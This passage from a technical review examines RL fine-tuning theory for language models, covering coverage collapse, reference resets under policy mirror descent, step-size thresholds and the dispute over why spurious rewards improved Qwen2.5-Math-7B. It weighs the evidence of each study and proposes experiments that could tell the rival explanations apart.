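The theory's clearest success is in choosing where to centre the trust region. The performance difference identity implies that the natural centre is the sampler's probabilities, contrary to common practice, and the experiment that changed only the centre confirmed this. DPPO's focus on distributions instead of single ratios is another good idea from the theory, although DPPO's thresholds came from elsewhere.

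The evidence only partly confirms the theory's diagnosis. The gap between sampler and learner is dangerous, as the theory predicts. But in the quadratic bound the danger comes from small differences that accumulate over thousands of tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues prevented collapse by blocking a few very large changes. Cai and colleagues measured cumulative ratios drifting away from 1 while token ratios stayed near it, but products of many noisy ratios tend to do that whether or not the drift harms training. A direct test would hold the per-token divergence fixed, vary the response length, and compare the surrogate's predictions with rewards on fresh rollouts.

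None of these bounds guarantees improvement for a realistic update, but a much simpler inequality limits how much expected reward can fall. Expected reward can't change by more than the TV distance between the two policies' whole-response distributions, which is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A developer can estimate $K$ by averaging the log-ratio over fresh rollouts from the sampler, although the estimate could be too low if the rollouts miss rare, extreme responses. If $K$ is 0.01, accuracy can't have fallen by more than about 7 percentage points.

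## Global convergence and the base model's chance of a correct answer

A training run can stall because its policy is already good or because its gradient has become too small to be useful. Proofs of convergence to a stationary point apply in both cases. Global convergence theory distinguishes them by tracking how often the current policy produces a best response.

In the two-response policy from earlier, where the right response has probability $p$ and the gradient is $p(1-p)$, the reward falls short of its maximum by $1-p$. The shortfall is therefore exactly $1/p$ times the gradient. For softmax policies in general, theorists prove inequalities of the form

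$$J^\star-J(\pi)\;\le\;c\,\Big\lVert\frac{\pi^\star}{\pi}\Big\rVert_\infty\lVert\nabla J(\pi)\rVert$$

where $c$ is a constant and the middle factor is the largest ratio between an optimal policy's probability for a response and the current policy's. A small gradient therefore guarantees a good policy only if this ratio stays moderate during training.

### Coverage

Let $\mathcal Y_x^\star$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. With a 0/1 checker, these are the correct responses. Huang and colleagues define the coverage of a policy as

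$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y_x^\star\mid x)}\right]$$

The average number of attempts needed for a first success on a prompt is one divided by the pass rate. Coverage is the mean of this number over the prompts, so lower coverage is better. For three prompts with pass rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the average numbers of attempts are 2, 10 and 100, and coverage is 112/3, or about 37.

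The hardest prompt contributes 100 of the 112 attempts, and a single prompt can dominate even a much larger set. If 999 prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and one has a pass rate of one in a million, that one prompt lowers the mean pass rate only from 0.5 to 0.4995 but raises coverage from 2 to about 1,002. A prompt that the model can never solve makes coverage infinite. Removing a few prompts that the model never or almost never solves can greatly change a bound based on coverage while hardly changing the expected reward.

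Coverage does give a useful bound for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance of missing a best response is at most $\mathcal C/N$. For the three prompts above, the bound guarantees a failure rate below 5% with 747 draws, though only 189 are needed. Huang and colleagues ask which training algorithms have a similar guarantee while using resources that grow only polynomially in the base model's coverage.

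### How REINFORCE can lose the best response

REINFORCE has no such guarantee. The proof uses a single prompt with one best response, one near miss and many worthless responses. For a target error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the problem is:

| Response | Reward | Base model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Near miss | 0.97 | 1/3 |
| 100 worthless responses | 0 | 1/200 each |

Each response has its own logit, and the exact gradient for response $i$ is $\pi(i)\,(r(i)-J)$. At the start $J$ is 0.49, so the gradient is 0.085 for the best response and 0.16 for the near miss. Both logits rise, but the near miss's logit rises almost twice as fast. Each worthless response is so improbable that its logit hardly falls. The combined probability of the worthless responses shrinks mainly because the logits of the two good responses rise far above theirs, and during that rise the near miss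 gains a large lead over the best response.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse, meaning that the best response becomes rarer while expected reward rises. Once the near miss has nearly all the probability, the gradient for the best response is only about 0.03 times its tiny probability, so recovery is very slow. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the policy to reach the target, the penalty's weight can be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$, which is too weak to have much effect until coverage is already poor.

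The theorem's constants are less alarming than the word "exponential" suggests. With a KL penalty and the largest allowed learning rate, the proof guarantees that REINFORCE takes at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{126\sqrt\varepsilon}$$

steps. For an error of 0.01, this is less than one step. The guaranteed coverage at the worst point is only 1.7, although the base model starts at 6, so the theorem doesn't even establish a collapse at this accuracy. For an error of 0.001 the bound is 681 steps, and for 0.0001 it is 57 billion. The theorem becomes informative only when a policy must learn to prefer a reward of 1 to a reward of about 0.997 or more.

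The mechanism also requires a near miss, which a 0/1 checker doesn't provide. With 0/1 rewards, exact gradients, a separate logit for each response and no KL penalty, every correct response's logit rises and every wrong one's falls, so the chance of a correct answer can't decrease. Collapse under RLVR would have to come from something else, such as sampling noise or weights shared between prompts. Graded rewards, such as the fraction of unit tests passed, a length penalty or a score from a learned reward model, are closer to the construction. Huang and colleagues don't demonstrate coverage collapse in a language model.

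### Why resetting the reference helps

The proposed repair is to replace the fixed base model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. In each round $t$, training aims to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current reference $\pi_t$. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and it becomes the next reference. This procedure is called policy mirror descent. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, up to normalisation, so a rare best response gains on a common near miss in every round. REINFORCE, by contrast, changes each logit in proportion to the response's current probability.

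Suppose the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time, with 0/1 rewards and $\beta=1$. If the reference never changes, the best pass rate that the objective allows is 2.7%, and reaching 95% would require lowering $\beta$ to about 0.13. If the reference is reset after each round, $\beta$ can stay at 1. The pass rate then rises from 1% to 2.7%, 6.9% and 16.9% over the first three rounds, and reaches 96.8% after eight.

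If every round is exact, the shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most $\beta\ln\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/t$. For the three prompts with coverage 37, this guarantees an error below 0.05 after 73 rounds, but seven are enough. The bound overestimates the number of rounds needed by a factor of about ten, which is good for this field.

Real training can only approximate each round. Huang and colleagues call their framework Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, and their main theorem allows for $T$ inexact rounds:

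$$J^\star-J(\pi_T)\le\frac{\beta\ln(2\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}})}{T}\quad\text{if each round ends within KL}\quad\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\ln(eT)}\quad\text{of its exact solution.}$$

In the same example, $T$ is 87 and the tolerance is $10^{-8}$. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, one exact round moves the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.11, so the algorithm must find that round's solution with an error about ten million times smaller than the movement. With 87 rounds, the theorem also guarantees that at least 79% of prompts keep at least half of the base model's chance of a best response throughout training.

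### Four algorithms under the theory

The framework covers several algorithms similar to ones used in practice. The last column assumes a coverage of 37, an error of 0.05 and the smallest possible problem scale, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | How it approximates each round | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Climbs reward minus KL, reusing one batch with unclipped importance weights | 300,000 |
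| PPO-Lite | Same objective, with clipped weights | 300,000 for linear policies; no step count otherwise |
| KimiPO | Fits $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ to the reward minus the prompt's mean reward | 3.3 million |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Fits differences in log-ratio to differences in reward between two responses | 300,000 |

Comparing PPO-NoClip with PPO-Lite separates the effects of the KL penalty and clipping. In the proof for PPO-NoClip, the penalty alone keeps the policy close enough to its reference for gradient ascent to work. Clipping adds nothing for linear policies, but for other policies it reduces the number of samples needed by stopping a few responses with huge importance weights from dominating a batch. Huang and colleagues assume that the inner loop finds a good enough solution, without showing that gradient ascent can optimize the clipped objective when clipping is active.

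PPO-Lite's sample bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of possible policies. For a model with 8 billion weights stored in 16 bits each, that logarithm is about 89 billion, and the bound is roughly $3\times10^{16}$ responses.

### Would a language model meet the premises?

The step counts require a softmax *linear* policy, in which the log-probability of a complete response is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. This is a simplification even for a transformer whose last layer alone is trained, because a transformer normalises probabilities at every token rather than once over all possible responses. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also change the features.

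The reward must also be a linear function of the same features. With a 0/1 checker, one fixed set of weights would have to give exactly 1 for every correct response to every prompt and 0 for every wrong one. The base model's features would then already contain a perfect verifier. Giving each response its own feature satisfies this premise trivially, but then nothing learned about one response transfers to another. It also makes the problem's scale $B$, the maximum feature length times the length of the reward's weight vector, equal to the square root of the number of correct responses. A million correct phrasings would make $B$ equal to 1,000, and the step count grows as $B^3$.

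Treating the whole response as one action is a milder assumption, but it makes each importance weight a product of thousands of per-token ratios. In the proof for PPO-NoClip, these weights stay below $e^8$ (about 2,981), but this bound depends on the linear policy and the strong KL penalty. Huang and colleagues present the linear model as a useful simplification and leave the effects of token sequences as an open question.

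### How many steps is 300,000?

The leading term for PPO-NoClip is $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}B^3/\varepsilon^3$. With coverage $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}=37$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $B=1$, it is about 300,000. $B$ can't be less than 1 if some response earns a reward of 1. The leading term omits factors that depend on the inner tolerance. If each round takes about one divided by the tolerance steps, as the proof suggests, the total is 8.6 billion steps.

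Published runs are much shorter. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 495 rounds of sampling and a 30-billion-parameter model for 300. At 16 updates per round, those runs took 7,920 and 4,800 gradient steps, so the guarantee would not apply to either, even without the hidden factors.

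That doesn't mean the runs were too short, because the leading term is also too large in a small example that satisfies the premises. Huang and colleagues designed the example to illustrate the theory. It has a best response with reward 1, a near miss with reward 0.8 and 100 worthless responses, and the best response starts with a probability of 1/16. For an error of 0.01, the leading term is about 34 million steps. Training reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps with resets every 100 steps, and in 520 steps with resets every 10, so the leading term is too high by a factor of more than 10,000.

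The example is better evidence for resets than for the bound. REINFORCE with a fixed reference needed 7,364 steps, so the better reset schedule was 14 times as fast. But the runs with resets also used a KL weight about 30 times as large, so the speedup doesn't isolate the effect of resetting. The larger weight is part of the proposal, because only resets allow such a strong penalty without limiting the final reward.

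### What developers already did, and what the theory predicts

The practice of resetting the reference predates this theory. DeepSeekMath reset it when its developers retrained the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 reset it periodically, as did ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training runs. Kimi K1.5 and K2 reset it automatically, because their loss compares the new policy with the one that sampled the current batch.

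*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that as training continues, the KL term can dominate the loss and the policy almost stops changing. Its remedy is to copy a recent policy into the reference and reset the optimizer's state. The theory explains why a strong penalty to a fixed reference eventually blocks progress. But this slowdown isn't evidence of coverage collapse, which occurs when the penalty is too *weak*. A policy held close to its base model and a policy that has lost its best responses can both produce a flat reward curve.

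Several successful recipes omit the KL penalty, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes for training reasoning models. *Scaling Up RL* argues that omitting it works mainly for base models that haven't had supervised fine-tuning. Still, these successes show that good results don't require explicit KL regularization with resets.

The theory's newer recommendations are to use stronger regularization, take enough steps between resets, and tune the clipping interval together with the KL weight. The number of steps matters because the policy equals its reference right after a reset, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. If the next reset comes after a single step, the penalty has no effect and the algorithm is plain REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues note that many recipes take only one to four steps in the inner loop. In their small example, 10 steps between resets worked better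 than 100, which suggests that more steps aren't always better.

The proposed clipping interval runs from $e^{-2/\beta}$ to $e^{2/\beta}$ when rewards lie between −1 and 1. A $\beta$ of 1 gives 0.14 to 7.4. The usual upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a $\beta$ of about 11, while DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04 would allow ratios up to $e^{50}$. These numbers don't transfer directly, since the theory clips whole-response ratios and PPO clips token ratios. Experiments can still test the predicted direction, which is that a stronger penalty should work best with tighter clipping.

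Direct tests are scarce, and the closest is in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains a model to move gradually from reasoning in one language to reasoning in another. Late in training, its method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. Removing both substantially reduced performance, but their separate effects are unknown because they were removed together. A proper test would vary the KL weight and the reset interval separately, keep the loss and optimizer fixed, and track each prompt's pass rate as well as the average reward.

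### The Kimi update

The experiments by Xu and colleagues bear on the regularization question indirectly. The least-squares loss needs a baseline for each prompt. The exact one is $\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta}]$, the same quantity that Ritter and colleagues estimate in OAPL. Kimi K2 uses the mean reward instead. Huang and colleagues treat this substitution as a bias that strong regularization must control, which is why KimiPO's step count is higher. Xu and colleagues show that the supposed error has a benefit. With unlimited samples, the mean baseline produces the exact solution to

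$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

The added $\chi^2$ divergence is the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1, so it penalises large jumps severely. The rewards and $\beta$ determine $\lambda$, so nobody has to choose it. For a prompt with a pass rate of 5%, 0/1 rewards and $\beta=0.05$, an exact round with the ordinary baseline would raise the pass rate to almost 100%, whereas the mean baseline raises it to 74%. The mean baseline limits the update more when correct samples are rarer, so a starting pass rate of 1% rises to only 38%.

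This caution is more useful with finite samples. Suppose one of 16 responses is correct, and each response's baseline is computed from the other 15. Under the ordinary baseline, the target is to make a wrong response 32 million times less likely, compared with 3.8 times under the mean baseline. Such an extreme target might destabilise training, and in the experiments the ordinary version was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger $\beta$, while the mean version remained stable.

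The method also compared well with alternatives on the AIME 2024 and 2025 contests. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.6%, against 13.8% for GRPO and 18.5% for on-policy training, which took more than four times as long per token. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0%, against 32.2% for GRPO. But GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole-response ratios, also reached 44.0%, so part of the method's advantage over GRPO comes from GRPO being a weak baseline.

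These runs don't support the recommendation to use much stronger regularization. For coverage 37 and an error of 0.05, the theory's $\beta$ for KimiPO is about 11, ignoring hidden factors. Xu and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 0.1. On the smaller model, 0.005 and 0.02 tied, and 0.01 was two points behind. On the larger model, 0.1 beat 0.01 by 1.5 points. This is too little evidence to establish a trend, and every value tested was at least 100 times smaller than the theory's. The hidden $\chi^2$ term may explain why such a small $\beta$ was enough.

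### When the base model almost never succeeds

Resets can preserve an existing chance of success but can't create one. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies how outcome rewards, which score only the finished response, limit what a model can learn in training. Its model is also linear with frozen features, but it generates one token at a time. Each prompt has a single correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$, and some set of weights separates the correct next token from the others by a margin $\gamma$.

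Instead of averaging attempts, they use a likelihood quantile. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of reward checks needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\Big\{\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\,k^N\Big\}+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

where $Q(\varepsilon)$ is the base model's likelihood of the correct response at the $\varepsilon$ quantile of prompts. This measure can ignore a few hopeless prompts. In the earlier set of 1,000, where one very hard prompt raised coverage to 1,002, the 5% quantile is still 0.5. But if the model has virtually no chance on 10% of prompts and the target error is 5%, the cost can rise to $k^N$. No algorithm limited to outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case.

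A process reward, which checks the response after every token, reduces the exponential term $k^N$ to roughly $Nk$, because the learner can find each correct token in at most about $k$ tries before moving on to the next. For $N = 128$ tokens and a vocabulary of $k = 32$, $Nk$ is 4,096, while $k^N$ is about $5\times10^{192}$. This reduction depends on a perfect checker for partial responses, which is much harder to build than a checker for final answers.

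Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a synthetic experiment of that size with 32 clusters of prompts. The base model's chance of success was below one in a trillion on four of them. Process rewards improved performance on those four, but outcome rewards never did. The failure of outcome rewards was almost inevitable because training drew about 4 million responses, or roughly 128,000 per cluster. At the initial success rate, the expected number of successes on each hard cluster was far below one, so only learning from other clusters could have helped.

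Their evidence from real models is weaker. They drew 64 responses to each of 500 maths problems from Qwen3-8B and from its base model. On the hardest problems, neither model gave a correct answer, which they interpret as a sign that post-training hadn't expanded what the model could solve. But 64 failures are consistent with a true pass rate of up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The sampler also excluded unlikely tokens, so it couldn't produce some responses that the model could in principle generate.

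Assuming a single correct response also exaggerates the barrier for typical RLVR, because maths problems have many valid solutions and a checker usually tests only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses in the right format succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Rewarding these correct guesses may reinforce bad reasoning, but it still provides a gradient.

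These lower bounds show which failures to look for in a typical run, but not how common they are. A developer can sample from successive checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts and see whether some pass rates fall toward zero while the average reward rises. Verifying that a pass rate is very low takes many samples. For example, it takes about 3,000 consecutive failures to establish that the rate is below 0.1%. If the pass rate was negligible from the start, resets won't help, and the developer needs easier related prompts, worked solutions or rewards for partial progress.

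## What synthetic and single-model experiments confirm

Papers that prove theorems about fine-tuning usually include an experiment, and its curves usually agree with the theory. How strongly this agreement supports the theory depends on which part of the argument the experiment could have shown to be wrong. Most experiments test only one part, which may be the algebra, the assumptions or the claim about practice.

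| Experiment | Link it tests | Result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with exact gradients | The algebra | The computed curve breaks the proved inequality |
| Tabular environment with sampled data | Whether the assumptions can hold together and the result survives sampling noise | The bound fails, or it ranks the settings wrongly |
| Small transformer on an invented task | Whether the result survives shared weights and token-by-token generation | Changing the supposed cause leaves the effect unchanged |
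| One language model on one benchmark | The claim about practice, for that model | A predicted number is wrong, or a control that should fail works just as well |

An exact-gradient bandit experiment, like the one Huang and colleagues used to illustrate resets, repeats the proof's calculation on a computer. It can expose a mistake in the proof or the code, but agreement with the proof is not evidence about language models. Tabular tests can do more. Su and colleagues used small games that satisfied every assumption of their theorem, and BRIDGE tested bounds on well-known games. Training a transformer on an invented task adds shared weights, although the experimenter still chooses how often the model succeeds at the start. To test the claim about practice, an experiment must use a language model and have a possible outcome that would contradict the theory.

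### The Gradient Gap

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, combine a general theorem with two bandit simulations and three language model runs. For one prompt with success rate $J$, let $g^+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses and $g^-$ the same average over wrong ones. The Gradient Gap is $g^+-g^-$, and the policy gradient is a scaled copy of it:

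$$\nabla J=J(1-J)\,(g^+-g^-)$$

In the two-response policy from earlier, the gap is 1 at every success rate, even where the gradient has almost vanished.

Suppose an update moves the weights a distance $\eta$ in some direction, and let $\Delta\mu$ be the component of the gap along that direction. Suk and Duan prove that the log-odds of success change by $\eta\,\Delta\mu$, with an error of at most $(L+8G^2)\eta^2$, where $G$ bounds the length of the gradient of a response's log-probability and $L$ bounds how fast that gradient changes. Because $\eta\,\Delta\mu$ grows with $\eta$ and the error bound grows with $\eta^2$, a large enough step can lower the odds of success even when $\Delta\mu$ is positive.

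A made-up policy with a single weight shows how a small step can raise the success rate while a larger step in the same direction lowers it. Before normalisation, a step of $\eta$ adds $\eta$ to the log-probability of every correct response, $4\eta$ to that of half the wrong responses and $-4\eta$ to that of the other half. On average this favours the correct responses. Starting from a success rate of 50%, a step of 0.1 raises it to 50.6%. A step of 0.5 lowers it to 30.5%, because half the wrong responses become 7.4 times as likely before normalisation.

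The theorems establish less than the sharp threshold described in the abstract, with convergence below it and collapse above it. Training converges if every step is at most $\Delta\mu/(2(L+8G^2))$ and the steps together make enough progress. Suk and Duan prove collapse by constructing a single problem on which the success rate falls to zero when the step is at least $60\,\Delta\mu/(L+G^2)$. Under the conditions of that construction, the two limits differ by a factor of between 540 and 960. Both limits give the same scaling for the threshold, but a developer who knew $L$ and $G$ exactly still couldn't locate it. On another problem, a step above the upper limit might do no harm.

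The way the safe step scales is more useful. For responses of typical length $T$, it is roughly proportional to $\Delta\mu\,(1-J)/T$. The constructed failure confirms the dependence on length but, as Suk and Duan note, not the factor $1-J$. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so its step already contains $1/T$, which might explain why length normalisation stabilises training. But as the success rate $J$ rises from 50% to 99%, the safe step shrinks 50-fold and GRPO's actual step only about 5-fold. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why accuracy levels off below 100%. The step of Dr. GRPO, a variant that normalises neither by length nor by the standard deviation, shrinks about 25-fold over the same range.

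### What the simulations and runs could have refuted

The simpler simulation is a bandit with 100 arms, one of which earns a reward. Each arm has its own logit and the gradients are exact, so every update raises the rewarded arm's logit and lowers the rest. The success rate therefore rises at any step size, with no threshold.

The other simulation shares weights across different contexts, so learning in one context can hurt another. Some contexts improved quickly and others failed, and Suk and Duan attribute the failures to overshooting. But in their collapse theorem, the alignment $\Delta\mu$ stays positive and accumulates while success falls. They report no gradual accumulation in the contexts that failed. Updates that point the wrong way for those contexts would fit that observation better, and they would do harm at any step size. Suk and Duan used only a step size of 0.1, and repeating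 the simulation at 0.01 would help distinguish the two explanations.

For the language model runs, Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of maths problems, using four prompts per step and four responses per prompt. The GSM8K run took 3,000 steps with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and responses of up to 256 tokens. The runs on the harder DAPO-17k and DeepScaleR problems took 1,051 and 733 steps, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Suk and Duan plotted accuracy on held-out problems against the cumulative alignment, the running total of $\eta\,\Delta\mu$ wherever $\Delta\mu$ is positive, and found the relationship they expected.

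It is hard to see what plot would have contradicted the theory. The cumulative alignment can only grow, and accuracy also grows in most successful runs, so the curve would slope upward whether or not the theory was right. The theory predicts that for small enough steps, the log-odds of success rise by between half and one and a half times the cumulative alignment. But Suk and Duan inferred the alignment from GRPO's gradient, using a formula that holds only up to an unknown constant, so the plot can't be used to check the slope. A collapse wouldn't have counted against the theory either, because nobody measured $L$ or $G$ and the step could have been above the threshold.

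The runs show that the quantity is easy to track in real training and behaves sensibly there. They didn't measure the threshold, because that would have taken several learning rates on the same dataset and each dataset had only one. They also didn't test the predicted dependence on length and success rate, because they changed the problems, the length limit and the learning rate together.

### Random rewards that improve a model

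Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also an unusually poor model for confirming a theory about rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO but replaced the checker with rules that contain little or no information about the right answer. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the starting accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500.

| A response earns a reward of 1 if | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
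|---|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| it gives the model's own most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| a coin comes up heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| it puts some answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The gains also depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every rule except the coin-flip reward. OLMo 2 models gained significantly only from correct rewards, and Llama 3 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious ones.

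Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and, unable to run it, generated the output itself. These answers were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 of the 21.4 points.

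They also induced the habit without any training, by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2%. Code can't be the whole explanation, though, because MATH-500 accuracy rose as much as before when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

### The dispute over clipping

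The model learned to use code reasoning more often, but that doesn't explain why random rewards would cause the change. The model's tendency to be right doesn't explain it either, because, as Shao and colleagues point out, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If most rewarded responses are correct, so are most penalised ones, and without clipping the average update is zero.

Clipping can upset this balance. With a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops receiving upward pushes once it passes 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so it always receives upward pushes, but it stops receiving downward ones below 0.72. Random rewards would then gradually favour whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but attribute the gains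 to this bias in the February 2026 revision.

Their main evidence is a comparison over about 650 steps, in which the clipped run improved and none of three unclipped versions did. But they report that unclipped runs with other random seeds can improve or decline by chance, so a comparison of a few runs is weak evidence.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model trained on random rewards also improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before its gradients exploded.

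These experiments seriously challenge the clipping explanation, but the theorem adds little. Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't supply a useful signal. But under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, so its size doesn't affect what the model learns on average. A steady bias 1/17 the size of a random fluctuation overtakes the accumulated fluctuation after about 17² = 289 steps, and the original runs lasted 300. The factor of 17 also assumes that every token has a probability of at least one in a million. If the minimum is one in ten million, the guaranteed ratio falls to 0.002.

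Their alternative explanation is that random rewards destroy less useful signal in strong models. The useful signal is the total advantage that an accurate checker would give to the correct responses. With $n$ correct responses in a group of $G$, the expected loss of useful signal is $n(G-n)/G$, which is the same for 2 correct responses out of 16 as for 14. This loss equals the entire useful signal, so correct responses get no net advantage on average, however strong the model is. The explanation may help to show why some runs fluctuate more than others, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

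### Contamination

Another proposed explanation for Qwen's gains is contamination, meaning that benchmark problems and their solutions were in its pretraining data (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

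This is strong evidence of contamination, and it fits the small gains on AIME 2025. But contamination competes with the clipping account less directly than the dispute suggests. The two could both be true, because memorised solutions would explain why favouring the model's likely responses raises its score, but not why training favours those responses.

Chen and colleagues object that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained little, while the distilled Llama did well. The smaller model's result suggests that contamination isn't enough on its own. The Llama result can't show that contamination is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's base and teacher both showed contamination on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to find the layers where training activates memorised answers. But it treats any question that was wrong before training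 and right afterwards as leaked, so it would also count a real improvement as memorisation.

The starting score is also in doubt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the original study, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least outperform a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. Chen and colleagues also used a different prompt from the original study, which might account for some of the disagreement.

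### Why one family can't support a law

The hypothesis that rewards unrelated to correctness can't improve accuracy follows from the zero average update. A researcher who tested it on Llama or OLMo would probably have confirmed it, but the same experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have refuted it. Adding seeds, benchmarks or a second model size wouldn't have revealed that the result depended on the model family. Models in a family share much of their pretraining data, so for any claim that depends on pretraining, testing a whole family is close to making a single observation.

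The problem is worse for a theory that claims to explain *why* a method works. If its only evidence is that accuracy rose on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards might have produced the same rise. Suk and Duan's plots have this weakness, and a run with random rewards would have been an easy control. Many experiments in earlier sections also used Qwen models, but usually to compare methods under the same correct rewards. The problem affects these comparisons less, because a shared habit or a leaked benchmark can help both methods.

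### Toy results on language models

Some simple results also hold for language models. Chen and colleagues analysed how unclipped training with random rewards changes entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. For a policy with two responses, entropy should fall if the likelier response has a probability below 0.824 and rise if it is above. Language models often give their likeliest next token a probability above that threshold, and entropy rose in unclipped runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An earlier formula from Cui and colleagues, which leaves out clipping and higher-order terms, implies that entropy does not change under random rewards. The formula was wrong in both cases, since entropy rose without clipping and fell with it.

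A simple experiment also supported coverage theory. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Because these models differ in more than their starting rates, better evidence comes from runs in which Clay and colleagues changed the rate by fine-tuning. Training succeeded quickly when they had raised the rate and failed when they had suppressed it to almost zero. These results don't show that learning requires a starting rate above 0.5%, since 200 rollouts at that rate contain one success on average.

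Clay and colleagues also tested random rewards, and argue that they help a model when the prompts are narrow and harm it when the prompts are broad. In the Qwen experiment, the narrow set had 100 maths prompts and the broad set had 10,000 general conversations, so the number of prompts could matter as much as their subject. They attribute the effect to likely responses collecting more rewards by chance. This is true for uncentred rewards, but the objection about penalised responses applies once the algorithm subtracts the mean.

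### A discriminating test

A good test of Suk and Duan's theory would measure the threshold and check how it moves. If $\alpha$ is the learning rate, their formulas imply

$$\alpha_{\max}\propto\sqrt{\frac{1-J}{J}}\;\;\text{for GRPO},\qquad \alpha_{\max}\propto\frac{1}{TJ}\;\;\text{for Dr. GRPO}.$$

Doubling the response length should leave GRPO's highest stable learning rate unchanged and halve Dr. GRPO's. Raising the prompts' success rate from 50% to 99% should divide GRPO's limit by about ten and Dr. GRPO's by about two. These ratios don't depend on the unknown constants, so a researcher could predict them before training. The test needs plain gradient steps, because Adam's rescaling would cancel the factor $1/T$.

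For each of several families, the researcher would find the learning-rate limit at three or four response lengths by doubling the rate until training collapsed. The main rival explanation is training-inference mismatch, which can also make long responses unstable. Repeating some runs with the training software generating the rollouts would remove most of the mismatch. If the limit then stopped depending on length, mismatch would be the better explanation. If the limit for Dr. GRPO didn't fall with length in any family, the scaling law would be wrong in practice, even if it were valid as a theorem.

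The dispute over random rewards needs a different experiment, because its explanations disagree about other things:

| Explanation of the gains | With one update per batch, so that clipping can't act | On problems written after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping favours likely tokens | They disappear | They remain if the favoured habit helps there |
| The model recalls leaked solutions | No prediction | They disappear |
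| Strong models lose less signal | They remain | They remain where the model is already strong |
| Chance | Gains and losses average zero | Gains and losses average zero |

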